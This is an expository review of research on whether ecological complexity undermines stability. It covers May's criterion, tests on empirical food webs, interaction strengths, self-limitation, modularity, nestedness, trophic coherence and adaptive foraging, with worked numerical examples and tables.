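In *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems*, Jacquet, Moritz and colleagues (2016) tested May's prediction on 116 real food webs from seas, fresh waters and land, the largest such test at the time. Each web had between 6 and 54 species or groups of species. All had been built with Ecopath, a modelling framework used mainly in fisheries management, which balances the biomass flowing into and out of each group. The team converted the biomasses, diets and consumption rates into community matrices, much as the soil researchers had.

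They had no measurements of self-limitation, so they set every diagonal entry to zero and calculated the real part of the leading eigenvalue. Here this value is positive and equals the uniform self-limitation the web would need to reach the edge of stability, so a lower value means a more stable web.

Neither species richness nor connectance had a detectable relationship with stability, and the relationship with σ was not statistically significant. May's combined measure, σ√(SC), was related to stability but explained only 4% of the variation, so the title's "no relationship" is slightly too strong. Across the webs, σ√(SC) ranged up to roughly 200, which is the amount of self-limitation May's formula would require, but the amount actually needed stayed below 10.

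Webs with more links per species had weaker interactions, as May had expected, which partly explains the missing relationship between complexity and stability. The weaker interactions lowered σ√(SC) in the larger webs, but σ was still higher than May's criterion would allow. To find the other causes, Jacquet and colleagues randomized one or more features of each web 1,000 times while preserving S, C and σ. The slope in the table is the extra self-limitation needed for each additional unit of σ√(SC).

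| Version of the webs | Slope | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| As observed | 0.005 | 4% |
| Predator–prey pairs moved to other links | 0.003 | 0.2% |
| Predator and prey roles swapped at random | 0.006 | 0.6% |
| Correlation between the two effects in a pair removed | 0.06 | 20% |
| Strengths redrawn from a normal distribution | 0.24 | 65% |
| All of these features removed | 0.33 | 66% |

Every randomization made the webs less stable, but only two made stability clearly decline with complexity again. The larger effect came from replacing the observed interaction strengths, which included many weak links and a few very strong ones, with strengths from a normal distribution of the same variance. Giving otherwise random webs the observed distribution of strengths cut the slope from 0.33 to 0.06. The other important feature of the observed webs was that predators with a larger effect on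 their prey also tended to benefit more from them.

The distribution probably matters, even with σ held constant, because strong links do little harm when they are far apart. An isolated predator–prey pair only oscillates, however strong its effects, so it raises σ without requiring any self-limitation. Strong links become destabilizing when they share a loop, as they did after the swap in the soil example, and they share loops less often when there are few of them.

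This protection may fade in larger webs, since the shape of the distribution doesn't affect May's limit in large random communities. Jacquet and colleagues expect the shape to stop mattering at several hundred species. In some of the webs they examined closely, groups of two to five species often produced the most extreme eigenvalues. Ecopath models group many species of plankton and invertebrates together but separate the fish that people catch, so the real communities contain more species than the models do. The 37 webs with the finest detail gave similar results, but they too were small by the standards of random matrix theory.

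### How much of this anyone has measured

The results on stabilizing patterns come from matrices whose entries ecologists calculated from feeding models. Field experiments usually remove a species and record how the others change, so their measurements include indirect effects and the response to a large disturbance. May's σ refers to the immediate effect of a small change in one species on the growth rate of another. Kokkoris and colleagues noted that hardly any of the field studies that found mostly weak interactions had measured this immediate effect.

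In an Ecopath matrix, the predator's effect on its prey and the prey's effect on the predator are also calculated from the same estimated flow of food, so a correlation between them is partly a consequence of the equations. The equations are reasonable, since a predator can grow only on food that its prey loses, but the correlation isn't an independent observation. Jacquet and colleagues varied biomass, consumption and production by about 10% and found no effect on their results. This tests whether errors in the inputs matter, but not whether real predators feed in the way the equations assume.

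Neutel and Thorne (2014), in *Interaction strengths in balanced carbon cycles and the absence of a relation*, addressed part of the objection by deriving interaction strengths for two Antarctic ecosystems directly from independently measured flows of material. They also found no relationship between complexity and stability, a finding that covered 21 soil food webs, according to Jacquet and colleagues. Another study, of 21 webs on land and at sea, found a weak positive relationship. The evidence that complexity does not strongly reduce stability is therefore fairly consistent across studies, although some of them used the same webs.

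Even interaction strengths measured in the field can mislead. Berlow argued in *Strong effects of weak interactions in ecological communities* (1999) that a weak average effect can hide strong effects that occur only in some places or at some times. Suppose a snail has an effect of size 1 on barnacles at one site in ten and no effect at the others. Its average effect is only 0.1. If every link in a community behaved like this independently, with random signs, about one link in ten would be strong at any particular site, and σ there would be about 0.32. In a matrix of averages, σ would be 0.1, and May's criterion would allow ten times as many links per species as it does at a single site.

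Conservationists might also conclude from the averages that the snail hardly matters, although its loss would transform the tenth site. Ecologists would need repeated measurements under different conditions to tell a link that is always weak from one that is occasionally strong.

### How many species must limit themselves

Weak links reduce the amount of self-limitation a food web needs but cannot replace it, since every web in the comparison needed some. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries. If no species limits itself, this sum is zero, so either all the eigenvalues have zero real parts and disturbances do not fade, or at least one has a positive real part and some disturbances grow.

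It remains uncertain how many species must limit themselves for a food web to be stable. Barabás, Michalska-Smith and Allesina (2017), in *Self-regulation and the stability of large ecological networks*, distinguish self-limitation from regulation by other species, as when predators or a shortage of prey hold a population down. Self-limitation can come from fighting, interference or cannibalism within a species. Ecologists had often supposed that plants limit themselves by competing for space and light, and that this might be enough to stabilize the animal populations above them in the food web.

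Self-limitation in plants alone may not be enough to stabilize a food web. In a meadow, for example, two kinds of grazer might eat the same grass without affecting each other directly, with the first eating twice as much per animal as the second. If the meadow gains one animal of the first kind and loses two of the second, the grazers together still eat the same amount. The grass therefore doesn't change, neither grazer's growth rate changes, and nothing brings their numbers back. Self-limitation in the grass cannot correct this shift, but even slight self-limitation in both grazers makes it fade.

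Larger webs have many more such shifts. *How species interact in species-rich communities*, an account of how the research began, describes an attempt to prove that self-limitation in a few species would be enough for stability. In both computer-generated and observed networks, stability was practically impossible unless the vast majority of species limited themselves substantially. The exceptions needed unrealistic assumptions, such as that a predator's effect on its prey exactly equals the prey's effect on the predator in every pair, so the exchanges cancel, as in Thorne's test with equal weights.

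This finding is hard to check in the field. In *Patterns in intraspecific interaction strengths and the stability of food webs*, Van Altena, Hemerik and colleagues note that measurements of self-limitation, the diagonal of the matrix, are lacking, so they compared four assumed patterns in 11 soil webs. Jacquet and colleagues also lacked these measurements when they compared 116 webs. They added self-limitation in proportion to each species' biomass and still found no relationship between complexity and stability, but they acknowledge that in nature complex webs might have stronger self-limitation than simple ones.

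### When growth slows with abundance

Self-limitation could increase with the number of species if it depends on how abundant each species is. Mazzarisi and Smerlak (2024), in *Complexity-stability relationships in competitive disordered dynamical systems*, show that this can reverse May's conclusion. In a simple version of their model, species i has abundance xᵢ and changes at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ^α − Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xᵢ^β xⱼ,

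where the first term is the growth of the population and the second is the harm done by competition. The exponents α and β determine how fast growth and harm rise with the species' own abundance. Both are 1 in the Lotka–Volterra model. If α is 0.75, a population 16 times as large produces only 8 times as much growth.

When all species are alike, the outcome depends on the two exponents and on how competition within a species compares with competition between species:

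| α | β | Competition within a species, relative to between species | Stable with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Any ratio above 1 | Any number of species |
| 1 | 0.75 | 4 | At most 8 species |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 | At least 3 species |

In the last row, members of different species harm each other twice as much as members of the same species do. In a Lotka–Volterra model, one species would drive out the others. Here, growth per unit of abundance falls as a species becomes more abundant, and it falls more steeply when the species is scarce. This fall acts as extra self-limitation, which is stronger with more species because each is scarcer. In units of the competition between species, self-limitation must rise by 0.5 to match that competition. The fall adds 0.375 with two species, which is too little, and 0.625 with three, which is enough.

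The reversal also holds with some randomness. Mazzarisi and Smerlak simulated communities with random competition, α = 1 and β = 1.5. As they had calculated, adding species eventually made the community stable when the mean and standard deviation of competition were held constant. This remained true when the exponents differed slightly between species, but not when they differed more.

Real populations may not grow this way. *Diversity begets stability* (2024), an earlier paper by Mazzarisi and Smerlak with Ian Hatton and Ada Altieri, argues that growth rises more slowly than abundance across ecosystems. Biologists have long known that growth in individual organisms scales with roughly the 3/4 power of size. Mazzarisi and Smerlak say that a similar pattern appears in whole communities, for reasons nobody understands. But a pattern across communities doesn't necessarily describe how a single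 population responds when its own numbers change, and stability depends on that response. The 3/4 rule also cannot hold for very rare species, because a population at one ten-thousandth of its former abundance would have to grow ten times as fast per head.

The result also covers only competitors, so it does not explain the stability of food webs like those in soil. Even among competitors, the result depends on how crowding affects growth. Mazzarisi and Smerlak point to another broad class of models, in which each species' growth per head depends on a weighted sum of all the abundances. In those models, adding species always reduces stability.

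## Does the pattern of interactions decide whether a large ecosystem is stable?

May's criterion depends on the number and strength of a community's links, but not on whether a link joins a predator to its prey or two competitors, or on how the links are arranged. The kind of interaction matters a great deal. Changing only the signs of the effects that paired species have on each other can raise the limit on the number of species more than sevenfold. The effect of the arrangement is less clear. Studies of the same pattern have reached opposite conclusions, mostly because they measured different kinds of stability or compared the pattern with different baselines.

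### Predators, competitors and mutualists

May drew the two effects within each pair independently, but in nature they usually come in certain combinations. A predator gains from its prey while the prey loses, competitors harm each other, and mutualists, such as bees and flowers, help each other. Allesina and Tang (2011), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, kept May's random network but fixed the combination of signs within each pair.

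The signs of interactions matter because a change in one species affects its partners, which then affect it in turn. If rabbits become more common, foxes increase and then reduce the rabbits, so the feedback opposes the original change. If one of two competing plants increases, it suppresses the other, which lets the first increase further. Mutualists also reinforce each other's changes. In May's model, the effects a species receives from many sources largely cancel, but these feedback effects add up when they all have the same sign.

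In a pair of species, the effect that returns to each one through its partner is the product aᵢⱼaⱼᵢ. In May's matrices these products add up to roughly zero, so the eigenvalues fill a disc. Predator–prey pairs make the sum negative, which gives a tall, narrow ellipse. Competitors and mutualists make it positive, which gives a short, wide one. Only the width affects stability, since the height describes how fast disturbances oscillate.

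*Stability of large ecological communities* gives the criterion for any correlation ρ between the two effects in a pair:

σ√(SC)(1 + ρ) < d.

Allesina and Tang drew the size of each effect from a normal distribution and then assigned its sign. The average size is σ√(2/π), so the product of two independent sizes averages about 0.64σ². Predators and prey have effects of opposite sign on each other, so ρ is −0.64 and the limit on σ√(SC)/d rises from 1 to about 2.75. If each pair is equally likely to be competitors or mutualists, ρ is +0.64 and the limit falls to about 0.61. The number of species allowed depends on the square of this limit.

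| Interactions | Limit on σ√(SC)/d | Species allowed if d = 1, C = 0.1, σ = 0.3 | Species in simulations with d = 1, C = 0.25, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 111 | 72 |
| Predator–prey | 2.75 | 840 | 482 |
| Competition and mutualism mixed | 0.61 | 41 | 28 |

The last column gives the largest community that was stable in at least half of 1,000 random draws. The formulas predicted 64, 485 and 24.

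The figure of 840 species depends on predators and prey having effects of similar size. If the two effects in every pair were equal and opposite, ρ would be −1, the ellipse would shrink to a vertical line, and a community of any size would be stable. But in the soil food webs, predators affected prey about a hundred times as strongly as prey affected predators. With that ratio in every pair, the average product would be 2% of the mean squared effect, compared with 64% in Allesina and Tang's model, and most of the advantage of predator–prey interactions would disappear.

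Allesina and Tang also found that a larger share of weak interactions makes predator–prey communities less stable when σ is held constant. The limit rises from 2.75 to 4 with uniformly distributed strengths, which include fewer weak links than the normal distribution, and falls to 1.7 with a distribution that has many weak links. When strengths vary more, strong effects are more often paired with weak ones, so the average product of the two effects is smaller. This seems to contradict the comparison of 116 food webs, in which a few strong links among many weak ones were stabilizing. The results probably differ because of community size. In small webs, a few strong links seldom share a loop, whereas the formula applies to communities in which every species has many links.

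In communities of mutualists, one eigenvalue also grows in proportion to SC because all the effects are positive. Allesina and Tang's stability criterion for pure mutualism is σ(S − 1)C√(2/π) < d. With the values in the table's third column, this gives a limit of roughly 40 species, about the same as for the mixture. However, halving every interaction strength would quadruple the mixture's limit but only about double the mutualists'.

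Coyte, Schluter and Foster (2015), in *The ecology of the microbiome*, applied this kind of theory to the microbes of the human gut. They found that cooperating networks of microbes can be efficient but are often unstable, so a host can benefit from competition among its microbes. Suppose each microbe has ten partners and gains 0.12 from each. If all of them increase by one unit, each gains 1.2 in total, which exceeds a self-limitation of 1, so the increase grows. If a quarter of the links become equally strong competition, the average net gain falls to 0.6 and the increase fades. Coyte and colleagues' result is theoretical, so it shows how competition could stabilize a gut community but not how much it stabilizes real ones.

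### Modules

A community is modular if its species fall into groups whose members interact mostly with each other. Ecologists measure modularity, Q, by counting the links within groups, subtracting the number expected by chance, and dividing by the total number of links. For example, if a web with two equal groups has 100 links, about 50 should fall within groups by chance. If 80 do, Q is 0.3. *Algorithmic reconstruction of trophic networks from open-access species lists reveals key organisms* (2026) gives typical values of about 0.2 to 0.4 for real food webs.

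May had suggested that communities would do better if their links were arranged in blocks. Stouffer and Bascompte (2011), in *Compartmentalization increases food-web persistence*, supported the idea with a model of how feeding, respiration and predation changed each species' biomass. More species survived in the long run when the web had compartments (modules), because extinctions spread less easily. The benefit was greater in more complex webs.

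Grilli, Rogers and Allesina (2016), in *Modularity and stability in ecological communities*, measured local stability instead, with mixed results. They built communities of 1,000 species in two groups and varied the share of links within groups. They then compared the self-limitation each community needed to be stable with the amount needed when the same effects were scattered at random. The difference depended on the average effect of one species on another and on the relative size of the groups.

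| Average effect | Two modules of equal size | Two modules of unequal size |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Moderately stabilizing | Less stabilizing, sometimes destabilizing |
| Near zero | No effect | Destabilizing |
| Positive | No effect | Destabilizing |

May's criterion explains why unequal modules can destabilize a community. A community of 100 species with about 10 links each, σ = 0.3 and self-limitation of 1 is just stable. If all the links move inside two modules of 50, each species still has about 10. If they move inside modules of 80 and 20 with the same connectance in both, species in the larger module have nearly 12 links each, more than the 11 that the criterion allows. The larger module becomes unstable, and so does the whole community.

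The opposite arrangement, in which every link runs between the two groups, was strongly destabilizing when most effects were negative. The two groups then behave like the two strongly competing grasses.

Grilli and colleagues also tried a more realistic food web, in which larger species eat smaller ones. The benefit of modules almost disappeared.

Much of the conflict arises because the two teams defined stability differently. Suppose a community consists of ten separate compartments, each with a 90% chance of being stable. The chance that all ten are stable is only 35%, so the community usually fails a test of local stability. But on average nine of the ten compartments are stable, so most species persist. A single undivided web with the same 35% chance of stability could lose species anywhere. Dividing a community into compartments can therefore limit the damage from instability even if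 it doesn't make instability less likely.

Direct tests of this containment are scarce. *Identifying compartments in ecological networks based on energy channels* criticizes an earlier study by Krause and colleagues that removed species from a food web with compartments. Krause's team assumed that predators shifted to their other prey in proportion to what they already ate, did not track how biomass changed afterwards, and compared the removal of only two groups of organisms.

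A compartment can also be a place. *Spatial compartmentation and food web stability* (Mougi, 2018) modelled food webs spread over several habitats linked by migration. Less separation could greatly increase stability, particularly with moderate migration, and strong separation was especially destabilizing in larger systems. Stouffer and Bascompte's compartments were groups of species that mostly ate one another, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. But a finding about groups of species cannot justify cutting a habitat into isolated pieces.

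It is also hard to decide what counts as modular. Grilli and colleagues compared their communities with networks whose links were random. But *Origin of compartmentalization in food webs* attributes the compartments in real webs to how species' diets are organized along a niche axis, a ranking that determines who can eat whom. A web can therefore be much more modular than a random network but only about as modular as one with realistic diets. In that case, an ecologist cannot easily separate the effect of modules from that of diets.

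The review *Networks as tools for defining emergent properties of microbiomes and their stability* found that nearly all the microbe studies it covered associated high modularity with stability. Some of these studies have a more basic problem: they used modularity as their measure of stability, so the association is as circular as MacArthur's index.

### Nested networks of mutualists

In a nested network, specialists interact with a subset of the partners that generalists have. One bee might visit clover, thistles and daisies, a second only clover and thistles, and a third only clover. According to *Nestedness-Based Measurement of Evolutionarily Stable Equilibrium of Global Production System*, a 2003 survey of 25 plant-pollinator networks and 27 networks of plants and fruit-eating animals found that most were nested.

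Simmons, Hoeppke and Sutherland (2019), in *Beware greedy algorithms*, credit theoretical work by Bastolla and colleagues (2009) and by Thébault and Fontaine (2010) with showing that nestedness can increase stability and help species coexist. The usual explanation is that species in nested networks share many partners, which weakens competition between them. Suppose an extra unit of clover harms thistles by 0.2 through shading but also supports 0.5 more of the bees that pollinate both plants. If each bee benefits thistles by 0.3, the thistles gain 0.15 from the extra bees, and the net harm is only 0.05.

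Allesina and Tang found instead that nesting reduces local stability. In their simulations with d = 1, C = 0.25 and σ = 0.2, the largest stable community had 20 species when it was nested and 24 when it had two groups of mutualists without nesting. Nesting concentrates links on generalists, so a change in a generalist's population affects many partners, which all reinforce the change.

A network of three bees and three flowers shows the size of this effect. It has six links, each with a strength of 0.4 in both directions. If every bee visits two flowers and every flower receives two bees, the network needs self-limitation of more than 0.8 to be stable. If the bees instead visit three, two and one flowers in the nested pattern, it needs more than 0.9.

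*Macro- and mesoscale pattern interdependencies in complex networks* describes how Staniczenko and colleagues (2013) measured nestedness by the largest eigenvalue of the table of links, with and without link strengths. When every link is mutualistic and equally strong, the same eigenvalue determines how much self-limitation the network needs to be stable. In that case, a higher nestedness score means lower local stability by definition.

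The disadvantage depends on generalists having links as strong as those of specialists. Allesina and Tang acknowledged that generalists' individual links are typically weaker. If each species in the example received a total benefit of 0.8, divided among its partners, the nested and even networks would both reach the edge of stability with self-limitation of exactly 0.8. The theory in favour of nestedness also includes competition among the plants and is about how many species can coexist, whereas Allesina and Tang assumed that all of them already did. Nestedness could therefore let more species coexist while slowing their recovery from disturbances.

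The support from field data is uncertain. *Bipartite graphs in systems biology and medicine* cites an analysis of 59 plant–pollinator networks that questioned whether nestedness increases species richness, and proposed a simpler measure, the number of partners a species has. Ecologists also disagree about how to measure nestedness. Payrató‐Borràs, Hernández and Moreno (2020), in *Measuring nestedness*, compared six metrics and noted that using different ones makes ecosystems harder to compare. Some researchers divide a network's nestedness by its highest possible value, but Simmons and colleagues found that a common shortcut fails to find this maximum. Using a maximum that is too low makes the network appear more nested than it is.

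### Food webs with distinct levels

The pattern with the largest claimed effect is trophic coherence, which describes how neatly a food web divides into levels. Plants have a trophic level of 1, and every other species is one level above the average level of its prey. In a perfectly coherent web, every predator is exactly one level above everything it eats. *Trophic coherence determines food-web stability* (Johnson, Domínguez-García and colleagues, 2014) measures departures from perfect coherence by q, the standard deviation of the differences in level between predators and their prey.

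In the earlier soil example, fungi are at level 1 and the nematodes that eat them at level 2. The mites eat both, so they are at level 2.5. The three differences in level are 1, 1.5 and 0.5, which gives a q of about 0.41. If the mites ate only nematodes, they would be at level 3 and q would be zero.

Johnson and colleagues proved that a perfectly coherent web is stable with even slight self-limitation if all its links are equally strong. Thorne's method of weighting species, described earlier, helps show why. Suppose prey lose 1 from each feeding link and predators gain 0.2. An exchange balances if the predator has five times the weight of its prey. In a coherent web, every exchange balances if plants have a weight of 1, herbivores 5 and their predators 25. Mites that eat both fungi and nematodes would need a weight of 5 for one link and 25 for the other, so no set of weights balances their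 web, and it needs self-limitation of about 0.24.

Johnson and colleagues then calculated how much self-limitation 46 real food webs would need to be stable, using these same two strengths for every link. Coherence explained 60% of the variation, and 80% after they removed cannibalism, which is itself a form of self-limitation. The square root of the number of links per species explained 46% with cannibalism included and 51% without it.

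Those figures are much higher than the 4% that complexity explained in Jacquet and colleagues' 116 webs. One reason is that Jacquet's team estimated a separate strength for each link, so weaker links could offset greater complexity. That can't happen when all links are equally strong. The layout of the web then becomes the main influence on stability, so the 80% probably overstates how much coherence matters in nature.

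To study larger webs, Johnson and colleagues built a model that adds species one at a time. Each new species picks one prey at random and then favours others at a similar level. When this preference was strong enough, webs became more stable as they grew, even though links per species rose with the square root of the number of species. This effect was strongest when most biomass was at the bottom of the web, and could reverse when most was at the top or when biomass varied irregularly between species.

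This helps to explain why Allesina and Tang found that realistic food-web structure reduced stability. With d = 1, C = 0.25 and σ = 0.2, their randomly arranged predator-prey webs were stable up to 482 species, while webs built with the standard cascade and niche models were stable only up to 417 and 202. Johnson and colleagues found that both models produce webs much less coherent than real ones, so the webs Allesina and Tang used as realistic lacked a stabilizing feature of real food webs.

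The assumed strengths of the interactions also matter. Grilli and colleagues report that in a later study, cascade webs were more likely to be stable than random ones when negative effects were stronger on average than positive ones. They concluded that ecologists need estimates of interaction strengths, as well as a diagram of who interacts with whom, to tell whether a network's structure is stabilizing.

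### Interactions among three or more species

All of these models assume that species interact in pairs. But in a higher-order interaction, a third species changes how two others affect each other, as when shrubs hide rabbits from foxes. According to *Stable coexistence in indefinitely large systems of competing species* (Mooij, Baudena and colleagues, 2024), Bairey, Kelsic and Kishony (2016) argued that adding species undermines stability when all interactions are pairwise but can promote it when higher-order interactions are present. Grilli and other colleagues reached a similar conclusion for competitors in 2017. Near an equilibrium, the community matrix still has one entry for the foxes' effect on rabbits, but its size depends on how many shrubs there are. Adding species can therefore change the interaction strengths in the matrix, which May's criterion treats as independent of S.

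### A limit on the number of partners

Mooij and colleagues asked whether a community of competing species can grow indefinitely if no species ever has more than a fixed number of competitors. In the simplest version of their Lotka–Volterra model, every species has a growth rate of 1 and a self-limitation of 1, and the two species in each competing pair harm each other with equal strength τ.

Coexistence can fail in two ways as competition becomes stronger. One species' equilibrium abundance can decline gradually to zero, so the equilibrium is no longer feasible. Or the equilibrium can suddenly become unstable while every species is still present. Mooij and colleagues proved that neither happens if the strength of competition, τ, is below a threshold between 0.62/k and 1/k, where k is the largest number of competitors any species has. These bounds do not depend on the total number of species.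 If each species has at most ten competitors, neither failure occurs at strengths below about 0.06, whether the community has a hundred species or a million.

This guarantee is stronger than May's local stability because the community reaches the same equilibrium from any starting point at which every species is present. It also covers feasibility, which May assumed. Species in some networks can coexist under much stronger competition than the guarantee allows. If links are random but every species has exactly ten competitors, coexistence is almost certain up to a competition strength of about 0.17.

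The proof also shows that if the largest number of competitors any one species has keeps growing with the community, at least one species must eventually die out. At a competition strength of 0.1, a single species with more than 100 competitors is enough to cause an extinction, however few links the others have.

Mooij and colleagues' result guarantees coexistence only when a species' competitors together affect it less than it limits itself. Communities with such weak competition are the least puzzling, so the claim that the result resolves the paradox of large, stable ecosystems is too strong. The earlier results on two-way links showed that the best-connected species can matter more than the total number of species. Mooij and colleagues extend this finding from local stability to coexistence.

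Field ecologists would have to determine whether real communities satisfy the condition. Mooij and colleagues cite evidence that most interactions between different plant species in tropical forests are close to zero, and that interactions among microbes are also sparse. But competition is often indirect, through shared food or space, so surveys can miss it. Utrecht University's *Why do large ecosystems stay stable?* suggests that real ecosystems probably have built-in mechanisms that keep interactions from becoming too intense. The paper itself does not test this, and it leaves open whether a limit on partners would have the same effect in communities with one-way links or with both mutualists and competitors.

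## Does it help when species can change their partners?

Nearly all the models so far fix who interacts with whom, and how strongly. But many real animals turn to another food when one runs short. Ecologists call this adaptive foraging, and they have observed it in small crustaceans, insects, birds and mammals. It matters for stability because a predator that stops hunting a scarce prey lets that prey recover. In Křivan's (2003) food-web model, two consumer species coexisted under a much wider range of conditions when predators switched between them.

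### How a predator shifts its effort

The usual model gives each predator a fixed total effort, such as its hours of hunting, to divide among its prey. Let w be the share of effort spent on one prey, g the energy gained per unit of that effort, and ḡ the predator's average gain across its whole diet. The share changes at the rate

dw/dt = G w (g − ḡ),

where G is the speed of adaptation. Effort moves towards prey that repay it better than average and away from the rest, while the total stays the same. Kondoh and Ninomiya (2009), in *Food-chain length and adaptive foraging*, note that the equation can describe either social learning or natural selection, since in both cases a diet that pays better spreads through the population.

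Suppose foxes divide their effort equally between rabbits and voles. Rabbits are common and yield 1 unit of energy per unit of effort, while voles have become rare and yield 0.4. Voles yield less than the average of 0.7, so the foxes shift effort from voles to rabbits. The table shows how much effort still goes to voles at three speeds of adjustment, if prey numbers stay the same.

| Speed of adaptation (G) | Effort on voles at the start | After 10 time units | After 50 time units |
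|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50% | 18% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.025 | 50% | 46% | 32% |
| 0.0025 | 50% | 49.6% | 48% |

When the foxes adjust at the highest speed, each vole's risk of being eaten falls by nearly two thirds within 10 time units. At the lowest speed, the risk hardly changes, and the voles may die out before the foxes have adjusted.

If foxes hunt voles with fixed effort, each vole's risk depends on the number of foxes but not on the number of voles. If foxes switch prey quickly, the risk rises when voles are common and falls when they are rare, which acts like self-limitation in the voles. Abundant rabbits also protect voles by drawing the foxes away, so two prey species can benefit each other without interacting directly. May's matrix can't represent either effect, because its entries don't change with abundance.

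### Kondoh's food webs

In 2003 the ecologist Michio Kondoh applied this rule to food webs with many species. He began with a list of potential links, which specified what each species was able to eat. He drew these links either at random or with the cascade model, which ranks the species and lets each one eat only those below it. The biomass Xᵢ of species i then changed at the rate

dXᵢ/dt = Xᵢ (rᵢ − sᵢXᵢ + food converted into growth − losses to predators).

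Here rᵢ is the growth rate of a plant or, with a negative sign, the death rate of an animal, and sᵢ is the strength of self-limitation. The amount a predator takes from each prey is proportional to the abundance of both and to the share of effort the predator spends on that prey. In Kondoh and Ninomiya's later version, only the species at the bottom of the web limit themselves. Barabás and colleagues had found that local stability was practically impossible unless most species limited themselves, which suggests that switching can partly replace self-limitation. The comparison is loose, however, because Kondoh did not test for local stability.

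He measured persistence instead, as the probability that every species in the community survived. He varied the number of potential links, the share of consumers that were adaptive foragers, and how fast they adapted. Without adaptive foragers, webs with more potential links were less likely to keep all their species, as May's result would suggest. When there were enough adaptive foragers and they adapted quickly enough, the relationship reversed.

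*Consequences of adaptive behaviour for the structure and dynamics of food webs* (Valdovinos, Ramos-Jiliberto and colleagues, 2010) explains the reversal by the number of alternatives each consumer has. A consumer with one possible prey starves if that prey becomes scarce, but one with ten can usually switch to another. The scarce prey can then recover, provided that other prey are abundant enough to be worth pursuing.

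Consumers use few of these alternatives at any one time. Kondoh and Ninomiya simulated webs of ten species with 45 potential links, and counted a link as active if it received more than 1% of a predator's effort. In over 99% of the runs, 9 to 17 links were active. Valdovinos and colleagues cite a 1991 proof that in a simple model of this kind, a web of S species has fewer than 2S active feeding links. Each link joins two species, so the average species has fewer than four active partners, however large the web.

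This makes Kondoh's result easier to reconcile with May's. May's criterion concerns links that are in use, and those stay sparse when consumers adapt. Persistence increased with the number of links held in reserve. The sparseness depends on a strict trade-off, in which a predator searching for one prey cannot search for others at the same time. If predators come across other prey while searching for one kind, they never drop any prey completely, and all the potential links remain active.

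### The dispute over realistic food webs

In the same year, Brose, Williams and Martinez objected that Kondoh's result depended on unrealistic assumptions. They used the niche model to assign potential links, so each consumer could eat everything within a continuous range along an axis, often taken to represent body size. They also made feeding level off when food was plentiful, whereas Kondoh had made it rise in proportion to the amount of prey. With these changes, persistence fell as the number of potential links increased, even though the consumers were adaptive.

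Kondoh blamed a side effect of the niche model, and developed this reply in *Does foraging adaptation create the positive complexity-stability relationship in realistic food-web structure?* (2006). The model raises connectance by widening the range of what each species eats. Fewer species then have nothing in their range to eat, and the species with nothing to eat are the plants at the base of the web. Webs with more links therefore had a smaller share of plants to support their animals. When Kondoh removed this effect, species were more likely to persist in more highly connected webs, with either kind of feeding and whichever model supplied the links.

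Tarantino's master's thesis, *Effects of Adaptive Foragers on the Diversity and Functioning* (2008), used the niche model and feeding that levels off, but fixed the share of plants at 40%. Lowering that share to as little as 10% did not change the main results. Species from a regional pool, usually of 20, repeatedly invaded a local community, which held more species when both connectance and the share of adaptive foragers were high. This supports Kondoh, but Tarantino also changed the foraging rule so that consumers always moved towards the diet with the highest intake, which Brose's equations did not guarantee. His species could also return after dying out, which Kondoh's measure of persistence does not allow for.

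Kondoh's correction holds the share of plants constant. If real food webs with more links have a smaller share of plants, the correction is unfair because it removes part of complexity's effect in nature. Tarantino cites published shares from 4% to 50%, but the low figures probably arise because ecologists often lump plants and other species near the bottom of the web into broad groups.

Adaptive foraging also does not reverse the effect of every kind of complexity. In the models that Valdovinos and colleagues reviewed, persistence declined as species richness increased, with or without adaptive foragers. Part of this decline can be simple arithmetic, as with the ten separate compartments, because all the species are less likely to survive when there are more of them. However, among communities of adaptive foragers, those with more species were more robust to the removal of a species.

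### Bees that choose their flowers

Pollinators can also redirect their effort, which matters to the dispute over whether nested networks are more stable. Valdovinos and other colleagues built a model that tracks plants, pollinators, floral rewards such as nectar, and each pollinator's preferences. In the model, as described in *Species traits and network structure predict the success and impacts of pollinator invasions*, plants produce seeds only from successful visits, and sharing pollinators with other plants can harm a plant. Lotka–Volterra models of mutualism leave out this competition for rewards and visits when they treat each partner only as a benefit to the other.

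According to the summary in *Mutualism supports biodiversity when the direct competition is weak*, nestedness increased competition and made these networks less stable when there was no adaptive foraging, but adaptive foraging reversed the effect.

A network of two bee species and two flower species illustrates why. A generalist bee visits clover and foxgloves, while a specialist bee visits only clover. The bees are equally numerous, and each flower species produces 12 units of nectar a day. If the generalist divides its effort equally, clover receives 1.5 units of effort and foxgloves 0.5, so the specialist gets 8 units of nectar and the generalist 16. Foxgloves then yield three times as much nectar per unit of effort as clover, so an adaptive generalist shifts its effort to foxgloves until both bees get 12 units. The specialist now gets 50% more nectar, and the foxgloves, which depend entirely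 on the generalist, receive twice as many visits.

*The role of intra-guild indirect interactions in assembling plant-pollinator networks* reports the same pattern in simulated networks that grew as new species arrived. Specialists persisted when pollinators adapted their foraging but otherwise lost out to competitors. The networks with adaptive foraging had more species and fewer links, and they most closely resembled observed networks. Field evidence also supports the assumption that pollinators favour the plants with the most rewards available.

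Switching partners may create some of the patterns whose effect on stability ecologists have debated. *Adaptive rewiring shapes structure and stability in a three-guild herbivore-plant-pollinator network* simulated a network that began with random links between plants, their pollinators and their herbivores, then underwent 100,000 successive attempts to replace links. The pollination links became more nested and more modular, the herbivore links became more modular, and the biomass of both pollinators and herbivores rose. If switching also produces nestedness in nature, a model that imposes nestedness but keeps the links fixed may leave out what keeps such networks stable.

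### When switching spreads extinctions

Rewiring, in which a species forms new links after losing a partner, can also do harm. Gilljam, Curtsdotter and Ebenman simulated food webs after the loss of a species and found that a predator able to switch to other prey could cause further extinctions. Ecologists had expected it to prevent them. In Linköping University's *The predator survives* (2015), Ebenman calls a change of prey "a double-edged sword", because it can save the predator in the short term and damage the whole food web later.

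The damage comes from predators overexploiting their new prey. Suppose a valley can hold 100 partridges, and a population of N partridges grows by 0.4N(1 − N/100) birds a year, which is never more than 10. Foxes that depend on partridges take 4 a year, and the population settles at about 89. Then disease kills all the rabbits, and the hawks that ate them start taking 8 partridges a year. The total of 12 is more than the partridges can replace, so they die out after about 25 years. The foxes and hawks then starve. If the hawks had been unable to switch, they would have starved, but the foxes and partridges would have survived.

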